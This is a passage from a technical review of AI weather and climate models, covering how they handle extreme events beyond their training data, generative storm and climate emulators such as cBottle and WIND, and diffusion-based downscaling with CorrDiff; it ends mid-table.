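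For scenario planning, this suggests more trust in a generated storm that is new to a coast than in one that is new to the planet. But even a storm of the right strength can have the wrong structure. Above the lowest kilometre or so, the winds circling a cyclone nearly satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre requires the pressure surface to drop by about 5.4 metres per kilometre towards the centre. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's don't within about 200 km of the centre, where the ring of strongest wind implied by the pressure field is too far out.

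The version trained on all the storms reproduced the balance no better than the one trained without strong cyclones, although it forecast the intensity of those cyclones much better. The missing balance therefore can't explain the failure to extrapolate, and enforcing it might not fix that failure. But the missing balance does matter to anyone who calculates storm surge from a generated cyclone's winds, because the surge depends on how far the strong winds extend as well as on how strong they are.

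### Dubai's rain in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. Another station in the United Arab Emirates measured 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. The flood gave researchers a real event with rainfall far above the local record but within the range recorded elsewhere in the world.

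Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, since accepted by *Science Advances*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's deterministic AI model, forecast more than 50 mm at nearly the right time. GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and the weather pattern right but forecast only about 25 mm.

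ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well. It is hard to explain how GraphCast could forecast nearly twice as much rain as the highest amount for Dubai in its training data.

The combination of wind and humidity was unprecedented for Dubai, although comparable levels of each had occurred there before, and it carried far more moisture north than any earlier storm there. GraphCast's training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more (up to 126 mm in 12 hours), and the model could have learned from them.

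To test this, the team took ten years of training data and capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged and fine-tuned GraphCast on the modified dataset. Its forecast for April 2024 fell to just above 30 mm. The cap should have made no difference if the model had been extrapolating from Dubai's own weaker storms. The model still forecast the pressure pattern correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates in 2024 hardly changed.

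The experiment shows that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain elsewhere to Dubai. It is less conclusive about extrapolation because the cap, besides hiding the heavy rain, trains the network to predict that such storms never bring more than 30 mm, however much moisture flows in. A model that could extrapolate might learn that false rule too. Deleting the storms and retraining from scratch, as with the cyclones, would be a cleaner test, but it required too much compute for GraphCast.

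The team also traced which parts of the world influence a six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. GraphCast's forecast depended on inputs from all over the globe, and AIFS's on inputs from a wide band of latitudes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence of translocation, since a model can use today's Atlantic weather without having learned anything about rain from past Atlantic storms. A simpler explanation is that the network uses many of the same parameters everywhere, so what it learns from one region also changes its forecasts for others.

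GraphCast did much worse on the heaviest rain across the whole region between 20 and 50 degrees north. For the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Its training data included even wetter storms, so the low forecasts weren't a failure to extrapolate. The team attributes them partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad features more readily than fine detail, which smooths out the peaks. One day ahead, FuXi forecast 44 mm for Dubai, well above the old local maximum, which shows how much smoothing matters.

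The team picked the five storms because they turned out to be extreme, so the forecaster's dilemma also makes GraphCast look worse here. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing could have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

There is little other evidence on events beyond the training data. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and judged that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. One of their examples suggests that similar past cases matter for cold weather too. The FuXi-S2S model predicted cold spells in Eurasia three to four weeks in advance, but did less well when the circulation was unusual and the training data contained few cases like it.

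### Dynamics or patterns

It isn't clear what a model has learned if it can apply what it learned from storms in one ocean to another, but can't forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. Sun and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which AI models responded realistically to small, local disturbances unlike anything in their training data. This suggests that the models learn some of the atmosphere's dynamics rather than just repeating past weather. They do less well on another test, which examines how tiny errors grow.

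In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. Small errors in its forecasts grew slowly, and at the same rate whatever their size. If errors doubled every two days, for example, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would extend the useful forecast by about 20 days, or ten doublings, and another thousandfold reduction would add 20 more. In a physics-based model, each further reduction adds less time than the one before.

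A 2026 follow-up by the same researchers found the same gap in GenCast, which is not deterministic and does not have the smoothing that comes with a deterministic design. Those two features, the most obvious explanations, therefore can't fully account for the gap. The follow-up also found it in Aurora and in NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for the rest.

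Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the lack of small, fast processes in the training data, and they used their toy system to rule out several other explanations. They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss, varying only which variables each network received and the time between samples. In the networks with the most complete data, errors grew rapidly and attempts to predict the past broke down, as they should. In the network with the least complete data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Squared error therefore can't be the main cause, since all 12 networks used it.

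They also repeated the forecasts and backward predictions with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. Observations keep correcting ERA5, which might have explained why networks trained on it behave oddly. PlaSim receives no such corrections, yet networks trained on its output, including a diffusion model, also lacked the butterfly effect.

A network that can predict yesterday's weather might have learned the weather as a sequence that runs equally well in either direction, like a film. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject this as a full explanation, because the same kind of network becomes much more like the physical system when it is trained on more complete data. What the network learns therefore depends on its training data.

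The researchers argue that the missing butterfly effect is a feature because forecasters mainly want the large-scale weather, which a network predicts better without the fast-growing small errors. Many physics-based models similarly omit sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. The researchers also point out that scientists' knowledge of the butterfly effect comes largely from physics-based simulations, which have faults too, so an AI model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with them.

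The comparison with sound waves is limited, as they acknowledge, because small-scale processes affect the weather much more than sound waves do. The feature argument is convincing for forecasts a few days ahead, since the scores support it, but it is much weaker for an unprecedented storm. The network has learned how clouds affected the large-scale flow on average in past conditions, and that average could be wrong in a storm with far more moisture. A physics-based model also approximates its clouds, but it at least calculates the large-scale flow from equations that hold in any storm.

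Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing processes are one reason AI models struggle with gray swans, but didn't test this. The cyclone experiment shows they can't be the whole reason. All the versions of FourCastNet learned from equally coarse data, and only the one trained without any strong cyclones failed completely. A network trained on finer data might still extrapolate better. Researchers could test this by repeating the cyclone experiment on output from a very detailed physics-based simulation.

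### Generative models and storms made to order

The versions of FourCastNet, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi used in the cyclone and Dubai studies are all deterministic. Tests of error growth have included generative models, but nobody appears to have repeated the cyclone experiment with a generative forecasting model such as GenCast. Such a model, trained without the storms, would probably fail in a similar way. Drawing samples would reduce the smoothing that made FuXi's rain too light, but it would not make up for the missing storms. FourCastNet trained without them went wrong within a day or two, before smoothing should matter much.

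The closest test so far used StormGen, a diffusion model that generates hourly rain maps for southeast Texas (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*). The model starts from the first hours of a real storm and a description of the storm the user wants. The team withheld from the training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the start of each one and asked for an extreme storm, without saying how long or intense the real one had been.

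For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the 32 generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. For a storm that lasted 48 hours and peaked at 100 mm an hour, those versions would last 38 to 60 hours and peak at 80 to 125 mm an hour. The share did not fall systematically for more severe storms. For Harvey, the model received a single hour of rain and produced 64 storms lasting 32 to 96 hours. The recorded storm lasted 71 hours.

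This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the result for cyclones. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather that a storm would become extreme, while StormGen's user specified an extreme storm. StormGen's training data may also have included storms that matched some of the withheld ones in length and others that matched them in intensity, so the model may only have had to combine the two properties. That is a smaller step than going from Category 2 to Category 5, but it is still useful for a city that wants to test its drains against a storm it hasn't had.

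A test of this kind can't show how often such storms should occur. For that, researchers need a record much longer than the training record, and only a simulation can provide one. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) uses a 1,000-year climate simulation to test DeepX-GAN, a generative model of heat extremes. The model trains on 36 years of the simulation, and the researchers compare its output with 660 years left out of its training.

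In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) built extreme storms by changing the starting state instead of the training data. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022, and looked for a small change that would make it hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Their program ran a two-day forecast with NeuralGCM, measured how far the result was from the target, calculated which changes to the starting state would bring it closer, and repeated this 1,000 times. A penalty kept the changes small.

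The final storm turned sharply west and reached 919 hPa, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. A plausible cause is that the hurricane merged with a trough of low pressure higher up. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane, not to the hurricane itself. But the storm's strength depends heavily on the penalty used to limit these changes, and Hakim and Agrawal call the choice of penalty arbitrary. The pressure was about 940 hPa with a penalty five times as strong, and 896 hPa with no penalty.

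The storm is therefore a scenario of unknown probability. None of the storms produced by 1,000 random changes of about the same size came close to it, and the trough was about as cold as any on record over Virginia at that time of year. NeuralGCM's grid points were also 2.8 degrees apart, or about 300 km, which is much too far to resolve the core of a hurricane. A version with a finer grid gave 929 hPa, which is reassuring, but it comes from the same family of models. A search like this will exploit any flaw that lets the pressure drop too far, so an emergency planner should want to see an independent physics-based model produce a similar storm from the same starting state.

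In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this problem by using a physics-based model, PlaSim, to produce the extremes. They trained an AI model on 100 years of PlaSim's simulated weather. On its own, the AI model got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, but it was good at predicting which of several PlaSim runs were heading towards one. Their program copies those runs, drops others, and continues the simulation with PlaSim, so the AI model only has to detect the early signs of a heatwave, not generate one outside its training data.

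## Climate in a Bottle and the sampling of global weather for a chosen climate

Climate in a Bottle, or cBottle, is a diffusion model from the chip maker Nvidia. Given a map of sea surface temperatures, a date and a time of day, it generates a state of the global atmosphere that could have occurred under those conditions. Unlike a forecasting model, it doesn't have to step forward from an earlier state.

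*Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents the generative model cBottle as a way to make very large climate simulations easier to use. Global simulations with cells a few kilometres wide now fill petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and only a handful of climate centres hold them. Someone who wants to study hurricanes near Florida has to search through years of output. cBottle condenses the data into a few gigabytes of network parameters, which users can run to generate new examples.

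### A coarse map, then a sharp one

The first stage works on 49,152 equal-area cells, each about 100 km wide. Its inputs are a label, the monthly average sea surface temperature, and the day of the year and time of day, which together determine the sun's position. Like GenCast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, but it does not use any previous weather. The output includes wind, temperature and the height of pressure surfaces at eight levels, plus 12 single-level fields such as rain, cloud water and sea ice.

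The label determines which of two kinds of weather the network produces. Half of the training data came from ERA5 for 1980 to 2017, and the other half from a five-year simulation with ICON, a physics-based model with cells about 5 km wide. The simulation wasn't adjusted to match observed weather, so its storms don't correspond to real ones.

The second stage sharpens the single-level fields sixteenfold in each direction, which gives 12.6 million cells. Processing them all at once would take over 2,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the network works on patches of 128 by 128 cells, about 800 km wide. At every noise-removal step, the program joins the patches into a global map and averages them where they overlap. Without overlap, seams appeared at the patch edges.

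This stage learned only from ICON, since ERA5 doesn't contain such fine detail. It needed surprisingly little data, because a single global map contains hundreds of separate patches to learn from. A version trained on four weeks of ICON output produced almost as much fine structure as one trained on 3.75 years, though slightly too little in the rain.

### Two suns and a memorised past

The coarse stage was harder to train and needed much stronger noise than image generators use. In training on photographs, the noise seldom exceeds about three times the typical size of the signal. Noise of that size hides the value in any one cell, but averaged over all 49,152 cells it shrinks to about 0.014, so a pattern as large as the contrast between day and night still shows through. The network learns to copy this pattern from the noisy map rather than create it from the time of day. When it later starts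 from pure noise, it has no pattern to copy, and one version trained this way produced sunlight in several wrong places. Brenowitz and colleagues solved the problem by raising the maximum noise to 200.

Only the largest patterns remain visible under such strong noise, and the record contains few independent examples of them. Forty years include only a few dozen El Niño events, for instance. The network can therefore learn to identify the date from the sea temperatures and reproduce the weather of that time. Two scientists at the Allen Institute for AI noticed this in an early release, where the generated values of the Northern Annular Mode, a large-scale seesaw in air pressure between the Arctic and the latitudes to its south, followed the real ones too closely.

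Brenowitz and colleagues now use copies of the network saved at three stages of training. The least-trained copy handles the strongest noise, where memorising is easiest. They think this remedy for memorising also makes cBottle's largest patterns vary too little and its warming trend too weak.

### Eighty-two years of samples

Climate in a Bottle tested its coarse stage by generating a state for every hour from 1940 to 2021, using the observed sea temperatures. Generating these states, about 720,000 in all, took roughly 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, or five seconds per state. It tested the fine detail separately, on a few dozen maps.

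| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Daily cycle of rain | realistic pattern, but too large a swing |
| Seasons | Arctic sea ice shrinks in summer in the right places |
| Average rain | 4% and 11% too much in the northern and southern tropical rain bands, up to 11% too little in the mid-latitudes |
| El Niño | rain increases in the central Pacific and decreases over Indonesia, as in ERA5 |
| Northern Annular Mode in 2018 | typical size 0.84, compared with 1.02 in ERA5 |
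| Tropical cyclones, 1980–2018 | realistic map of where they occur |
| Long-term warming | about half the observed trend |
| Extremes in the 5 km maps | temperature extremes too strong, rain slightly too heavy |

These results show that cBottle has learned what weather normally looks like in each place and season. They are weaker evidence of how well it would do in conditions it hasn't seen, because many of the comparisons use years from its training data. The cyclone map, for example, covers 39 years, 38 of which were in the training set.

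Users can also request a tropical cyclone in a particular place. This relies on a second network, a classifier trained to locate tropical cyclones in partly noisy maps. While cBottle removes the noise from a map, the program adjusts the map to increase the probability the classifier assigns to a cyclone at the chosen spot. In the published example, all three requested cyclones appeared in the chosen locations.

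cBottle also generates physically impossible storms when asked. Tropical cyclones need the effect of the Earth's rotation, which vanishes at the equator, but when the team requested two there, cBottle produced them, only somewhat weaker than normal. It also made one off Greenland. A planner who requests a storm therefore has to check separately that it is possible. As with StormGen, the planner can't tell from a requested storm how likely it is.

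### Weather without a yesterday

cBottle draws each state separately, so an error in one can't carry over into the next, which is an advantage in long simulations. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) examined ArchesWeather-V2 and ArchesWeatherGen-V2, two AI models that step forward in time. In these models' simulations, the global land temperature jumped abruptly at random dates between 1981 and 1994.

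The drawback is that consecutive samples are independent of each other. A storm over Ireland in the noon sample can be missing from the three o'clock sample. The samples can still show how often a July afternoon in Paris is hotter than 35 °C, but not how many such afternoons occur in a row or how much rain falls over the three days before a river floods.

Even monthly averages vary too little when they are calculated from unrelated samples. Suppose the temperature in a town typically differs from normal by 4 °C, and warm and cold spells last about five days. A month then contains about six independent spells, so its average typically differs from normal by 4/√6, or 1.6 °C. With eight unrelated samples a day, the month contains 240 independent values, and the typical difference falls to 4/√240, or 0.26 °C. Unusually hot months almost disappear, although each sample taken alone is realistic.

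Nvidia has tried two ways of linking the samples. One is a video version of cBottle, which generates 12 coarse maps at once, six hours apart, and so covers three days. In tests in the southern mid-latitudes, its pressure systems moved east at about the same speed as in ICON. Three days should be enough to study a short storm, but not a two-week heatwave.

The other is in cBottle-1.3, a later version that Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, describe. It still generates each map separately, but it links the random noise from which successive maps start:

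x_t = φ x_(t−1) + √(1 − φ²) ε

Here x is the starting noise, ε is fresh noise, and φ is about 0.92 for each three-hour step, so the correlation halves every 24 hours. The maps now change smoothly, but nothing in this formula makes a storm travel with the wind. Henn and colleagues don't expect the formula to produce correct dynamics, which they say would require training the network to step forward in time.

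*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much monthly land temperatures differ between members of the same ensemble. The variance was 2.84 °C² in five physics-based models, 2.37 °C² in five AI models and only 1.14 °C² in cBottle-1.3. The cBottle figure is probably too low, because four of its five members start from the same noise and differ only in which stages of training their networks come from, so they resemble one another more than independent samples would. A fair measurement would need new noise for every member.

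### Filling in what is missing

A network that has learned how weather variables relate to each other can also fill in missing ones. A programming error left diagonal stripes in ERA5's radiation fields, so Brenowitz and colleagues left those fields out of the training, but cBottle could still learn about radiation from ICON. To fill in the missing fields for a given day, the program adds noise to the known ERA5 fields, uses the network to remove noise from all the fields together, and puts the known ones back at every step. The generated radiation has to fit the clouds and temperatures around it, and it has no stripes.

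The network adds the radiation ICON would probably have produced under those clouds, not measured radiation. If ICON's clouds reflect too much sunlight, the filled-in fields will also show too much reflected sunlight.

Neural networks filled gaps in climate data before cBottle existed. In 2020, Christopher Kadow and colleagues used one to complete historical temperature records. Such records are missing whole regions rather than whole variables, and filling them in is easier to test because researchers can hide known values and compare them with the network's estimates.

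Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with WIND, a newer diffusion model. They gave it only 1% of the points on a global ERA5 map, about 290, and had it generate the rest. For most variables, WIND had smaller errors than a similar network trained specifically for this task. The known points were ERA5 values, though, so the test doesn't show how well WIND handles errors in real thermometer and rain gauge readings.

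WIND can do this without retraining because its developers separated learning about weather from learning a task. In training, it sees five global maps at six-hour intervals, each with a different amount of noise, and learns to restore them all. A user then describes a task as a condition on the finished maps:

A(x) = y

x stands for the complete maps, y for what the user knows, and A for the calculation that links them. For filling gaps, A selects the observed points. For recovering the weather within a day from a daily average, A averages the day's four maps. As WIND removes the noise, the program adjusts the maps to better meet the condition, weakly at first, while the network's estimate is still vague, and more strongly later. For a forecast, the program keeps the first map free of noise and the network generates the other four.

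This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. WIND's forecasts score worse than those of leading specialised models, partly because it uses a coarse 1.5-degree grid. A specialised network also made smaller errors when sharpening coarse maps. WIND's advantage was clearest when there was very little data.

### Translating weather between a model and a reanalysis

cBottle can also translate weather from one of its data sources to the other. The program takes an ERA5 map and runs the noise removal in reverse until only noise is left. It then switches the label to ICON and runs forward again. The large weather systems stay roughly where they were, while properties such as the amount of liquid water in clouds, which is nearly twice as high in ICON, change to ICON's typical values. Going from ICON to ERA5 would correct ICON's biases, at least as far as ERA5 is free of them.

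The translation can't be compared with a correct answer, because ICON never simulated that day. Brenowitz and colleagues instead judge it mainly by whether it keeps the original storms. This check showed that the overfitted version of cBottle added an entire storm system in the South Pacific, an error the corrected version didn't make. But their main example, a band of heavy rain in July 2006, falls within the ERA5 years used for training, so it's a fairly easy test.

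Correcting ICON's biases is riskier for a future climate. The network learned how ICON and ERA5 differ in today's weather, and applying that correction to a much warmer world assumes that ICON's errors would be the same there.

### Warming the sea

If a user gives cBottle the sea temperatures of July 2018, it generates weather that could have occurred that month. If the user adds 2 °C to every sea temperature, it generates a scenario of the weather over a warmer ocean. That scenario is useful only if the generated atmosphere responds to the warmer sea as the real one would, and realistic clouds and fronts don't show that it does. cBottle's training data contains no climate that warm, since the ERA5 part ends in 2017 and the ICON part runs from January 2020 to March 2024.

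The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tested this with eight AI models, including cBottle-1.3. The developers had to train on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014. The models then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 using observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so the last ten years were new to nearly all of them. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened.

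The AI models simulated the past climate well. Most had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, though only the AI models had been trained on ERA5. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño, but cBottle-1.3 and two others warmed too little in the last ten years.

Henn and colleagues then raised all sea temperatures by 2 °C and by 4 °C. In physics-based models, land consistently warms more than the sea in response. The hybrid model NeuralGCM and the purely data-driven model DLESyM both reproduced this. The two ArchesWeather models warmed, but without the extra warming over land. The other three, including cBottle-1.3, warmed the air over the ocean too little and implausibly cooled the land.

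Part of the reason might be the sea temperatures that the models are given over land. cBottle-1.3 fills the land with a constant 290 K (about 17 °C), which stayed the same when the sea warmed, so the network received a contrast between land and sea that was absent from its training data. But the ArchesWeather models also use a constant and didn't cool the land, while another model that did cool the land doesn't use one. Henn and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute, such as network design.

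Warming the whole ocean evenly is an artificial test, and a model that fails it may still be useful for the climate of recent decades. But the failure is serious for anyone who wants to explore the weather of 2080. A user who looked at only one generated map might not notice it, because a continent that is slightly too cold looks normal.

### The right past for the wrong reason

The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls success on past decades a "necessary but insufficient test" of a climate model. Baxter and colleagues showed why using the winds about 20 km above the equator, which switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months in a cycle that sea temperatures don't drive. cBottle-1.3's version of the cycle had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015.

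cBottle has no memory of the previous month's winds, so it can't have simulated the cycle. It must have recognised the period from the pattern of sea temperatures and recalled the winds that went with it. The other AI models failed to produce a regular cycle at all, which looks worse in a comparison with the past but is less misleading.

cBottle-1.3 did better on land temperature, which depends strongly on the sea. Leaving aside the long-term trend, its yearly ups and downs correlated with ERA5 at 0.78 in the training years and 0.87 afterwards. Yet its land was 0.85 °C too cold on average in 2015–2024, compared with 0.04 °C in the training years. It would therefore be reasonable to use it to study how a warm or cool year in the Pacific affects the continents, and unwise to use it to estimate how much they will warm.

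A good way to find out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons is to change one input and hold the others fixed. Baxter and colleagues did this with ACE2-ERA5, an AI model that does take carbon dioxide as an input. Given the observed sea temperatures and rising carbon dioxide, it reproduced the warming over land since 1981. When they held carbon dioxide constant and let the sea warm as before, the simulated land stopped warming. In physics-based models, the same change reduces land warming by only about a third, from 0.90 to 0.60 °C over 34 years, because most of that warming comes through the ocean. Both inputs rose together in the training data, and the network had learned to link land warming to carbon dioxide instead of sea temperature. This error doesn't matter for reproducing the past, but the model would give wrong results for a scenario in which the two change at different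 rates.

Physics-based models also have errors. In the tropics, their upper air warms almost twice as fast as in ERA5, and some of the AI models come closer. In Landsberg and colleagues' comparison, monthly temperatures varied too much in the physics-based ensemble and somewhat too little in the AI ensemble, which was closer to ERA5 overall. Agreement with a physics-based model therefore supports a scenario most when the result has a well-understood cause, as the stronger warming of land does.

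### A faithful copy of a climate model

ERA5 lacks warmer climates, but an emulator can learn them from climate model simulations. In *Towards Unified Diffusion Models for Multi-Model Climate Emulation at Scale*, Immorlano, Draxler and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on simulations by nine climate models for 1850 to 2100. A user chooses a climate model, a day, a year and a level of greenhouse gases, and the emulator generates a global map of that day's temperature on a grid of about 250 km. It covers only temperature and, like the original cBottle, generates each map independently.

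For three of the nine models, Immorlano and colleagues trained the emulator only on simulations up to 2014. It had to predict each one's future warming from that model's past and from how the other six warmed. They compared it with two simpler emulators. One multiplies global warming by a fixed factor for each place, and the other, a Gaussian process, fits smooth curves with a margin of error. The simpler emulators usually predicted average temperatures better, but they had an advantage because their training data included each test model's future under high emissions.

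The diffusion model was clearly better than the Gaussian process on the full range of daily temperatures. For one test model in 2080–2100, its CRPS was 1.05, compared with 3.32 for the Gaussian process (lower is better). A user who needs only a region's average warming can therefore use the Gaussian process, which is simpler and takes less compute, while one who needs the frequency of very hot days has a reason to prefer the diffusion model.

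The emulator also makes it easy to compare emission scenarios. Random maps for 17 October 2100 under two scenarios differ mainly because the weather differs. If both maps start from the same noise, most of that difference cancels and the effect of the emissions remains. Immorlano and colleagues estimate that this gives the same precision with 50 to 300 times fewer samples. However precise, the result will still be wrong if the emulator responds too weakly to greenhouse gases.

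The scores, too, measure only how well the emulator reproduces other climate models. If all nine models warmed a region too slowly, an emulator that did the same would score well. cBottle, for example, can reproduce a fault in ICON, which simulates too much variation in rain in a band just south of the equator in the eastern Pacific, a common fault of climate models. The band appears when cBottle is given the ICON label but not when it is given the ERA5 label. Including the band makes cBottle a more accurate emulator of ICON, but it would mislead someone planning a reservoir in Ecuador.

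So the emulator needs two separate checks. The first compares its output with simulations kept out of its training, to test how well it reproduces the climate model. The second tests whether the climate model itself is right about the climate, using evidence such as how well it reproduced past warming. Drawing more samples from the emulator cannot add to that evidence.

### Storm Bernd in a warmer world

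Storm Bernd caused catastrophic floods in western Germany in July 2021. Aich and colleagues used WIND to estimate how much more rain the storm would have brought in a world 2 °C warmer.

They warmed the starting state by 2 °C everywhere and raised the humidity by 14%, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree. They made 50 forecasts of 24 hours each. With nothing holding the global averages in place, WIND drifted back towards the climate it had learned, and peak rain increased by only 7.0%. In a second set, they used WIND's conditions to keep the global averages of temperature and humidity at the higher values while local weather developed freely, and peak rain increased by 13.9% on average.

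Aich and colleagues point out that this is close to the 14% expected from theory. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they had added about 14% more moisture themselves. The storm stayed in the same place and its winds changed by less than 1%, so its rain increased by about the same proportion as the moisture. The experiment shows that WIND links moisture and rain sensibly, but it doesn't test whether a warmer climate would have changed the storm's path, its speed or the strength of its updraughts, which could make the rain much heavier or lighter than the simple rule suggests.

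In the most extreme of the 50 forecasts, rain at one location increased by 56.9%. A flood planner might want to use that case, but can't assume it has a 1-in-50 chance of happening. WIND's training data included no such climate, and the model also made the original storm too weak, probably in part because of its coarse grid. Aich and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and describe local extremes like this one as plausible possibilities rather than causal predictions.

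In the free forecasts, WIND lost half of the extra rain within a day. A generator that returns this quickly to the climate of its training data will make warm scenarios too mild unless an imposed condition stops it from drifting back, and the choice of that condition partly determines the result. A stronger test would simulate Bernd in a detailed physics-based model with a warmer sea and warmer surroundings, let the model calculate the humidity over Germany, and compare the change in rain with WIND's.

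## Local detail generated from coarse climate data, and what counts as hallucination

The floods of July 2021 struck towns in narrow valleys that are far too small for WIND's grid to resolve. Many global climate models have grids nearly as coarse. Producing the missing local detail is called downscaling. Traditionally, a physics-based model simulates one region on a fine grid and takes the weather at the region's edges from a global model. This is slow, so climate centres can complete only a few runs. A neural network can learn from pairs of coarse and fine maps and then produce new fine maps with much less computing, but it has to invent much of the detail.

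### Many local states for one coarse state

A coarse cell 25 km wide covers the same area as about 156 cells that are 2 km wide. Suppose its average rainfall is 5 mm, and the temperature and humidity suggest a shower that drops 50 mm on a tenth of the cell and leaves the rest dry. The coarse data doesn't show which tenth, so a network trained to minimize squared error will predict 5 mm everywhere, which is too little rain to flood any streets.

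A generative network puts the 50 mm in a different neighbourhood in each sample. If drains overflow at 30 mm, the samples give every neighbourhood a 10% chance of flooding. They also show that some neighbourhood will certainly flood, which matters to a fire service responsible for the whole cell.

Several samples therefore show the uncertainty that remains given the coarse data better than the blurred average does, provided that each kind of outcome appears as often as it would in reality under the same coarse conditions.

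### The average first, then the rest

CorrDiff, a downscaling model from Nvidia and Taiwan's weather service, separates the predictable part of the local weather from the random part. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes how it turns ERA5 maps of the area around Taiwan, with cells 25 km wide, into maps with 2 km cells. A first network predicts the average of the possible fine maps, μ. A diffusion model then generates the remainder, r, and the program adds the two:

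x = μ + r

The developers first tried to generate the whole map by diffusion, as cBottle's sharpening stage does, but the network learned slowly and its maps were incoherent. The remainder, which is the difference between the first network's prediction and the true map, is easier to learn because it varies less. If the temperature in a town has a standard deviation of 6 °C over the year and the first network's prediction is typically within 1 °C of the true value, the diffusion model has to generate variations of only 1 °C.

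The high-resolution maps came from the Taiwanese weather service's regional physics-based model, which takes in radar observations. The team trained CorrDiff on hourly maps from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on 205 randomly chosen times in 2021. It generates temperature, two wind components and radar reflectivity, the strength of the radar echo from rain. ERA5 contains no radar reflectivity, so CorrDiff must infer it from the other variables.

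| Variable | CorrDiff, 32 samples | First network alone | Interpolated ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| East–west wind (m/s) | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| North–south wind (m/s) | 0.95 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | 1.90 | 2.51 | not available |

The scores are CRPS, which for a single map equals the average absolute error. CorrDiff's are 14–24% better than the first network's, but the average of its 32 samples is about as accurate as the first network's map. The gain therefore comes from representing the uncertainty, not from a more accurate best guess. The better score also doesn't show that the detail is realistic. If a map's errors follow a bell curve, making many samples by adding the right amount of random scatter at each point would improve the CRPS by 29%, even if the samples looked like static.

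Power spectra, which measure how much a map varies at each length scale, are better evidence of realism. The diffusion step restored much of the variation missing from the first network's maps, most of all in radar reflectivity. It added little to temperature, which depends largely on the height of the terrain. In a cold front from February 2022, CorrDiff sharpened the changes in wind and temperature and placed the strong radar echoes beside them, as in a real front.

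CorrDiff also strengthened Typhoon Haikui of September 2023, but not to the intensity in the regional model. The highest winds were about 27 metres per second in ERA5, 40 in CorrDiff and 50 in the regional model. The ring of strongest wind was 75 km from the centre in ERA5, 50 km in CorrDiff and 25 km in the regional model. Although CorrDiff made Haikui too wide, it tended to make typhoons too small across a larger set of typhoon maps from 1980 to 2020. Typhoons were extremely rare in the training data.

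Mardani and colleagues report that CorrDiff is at least 22 times faster than the regional model and uses about 1,300 times less energy. But its samples resemble one another too closely, so the regional model's value often falls outside their range. CorrDiff also generates each map separately, as the original cBottle does, so its showers may not move realistically from one hour to the next.

### Ninety-six years of rain over France

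A simpler emulator may be good enough to generate the decades of local weather that a climate study needs. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (Legasa, Doury and colleagues, 2026) describes four networks trained to reproduce the daily rain that a regional climate model simulates over most of France and part of Spain. The regional model's cells are about 12.5 km wide. The networks received its temperature, humidity, wind and pressure averaged over cells about 150 km wide, but not its rain.

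The team trained the models on simulations of the past and of a high-emissions future, and tested them on a moderate-emissions future from 2005 to 2100.

| Emulator | Method | Typical daily error | Time to generate 96 years once |
|---|---|---|---|
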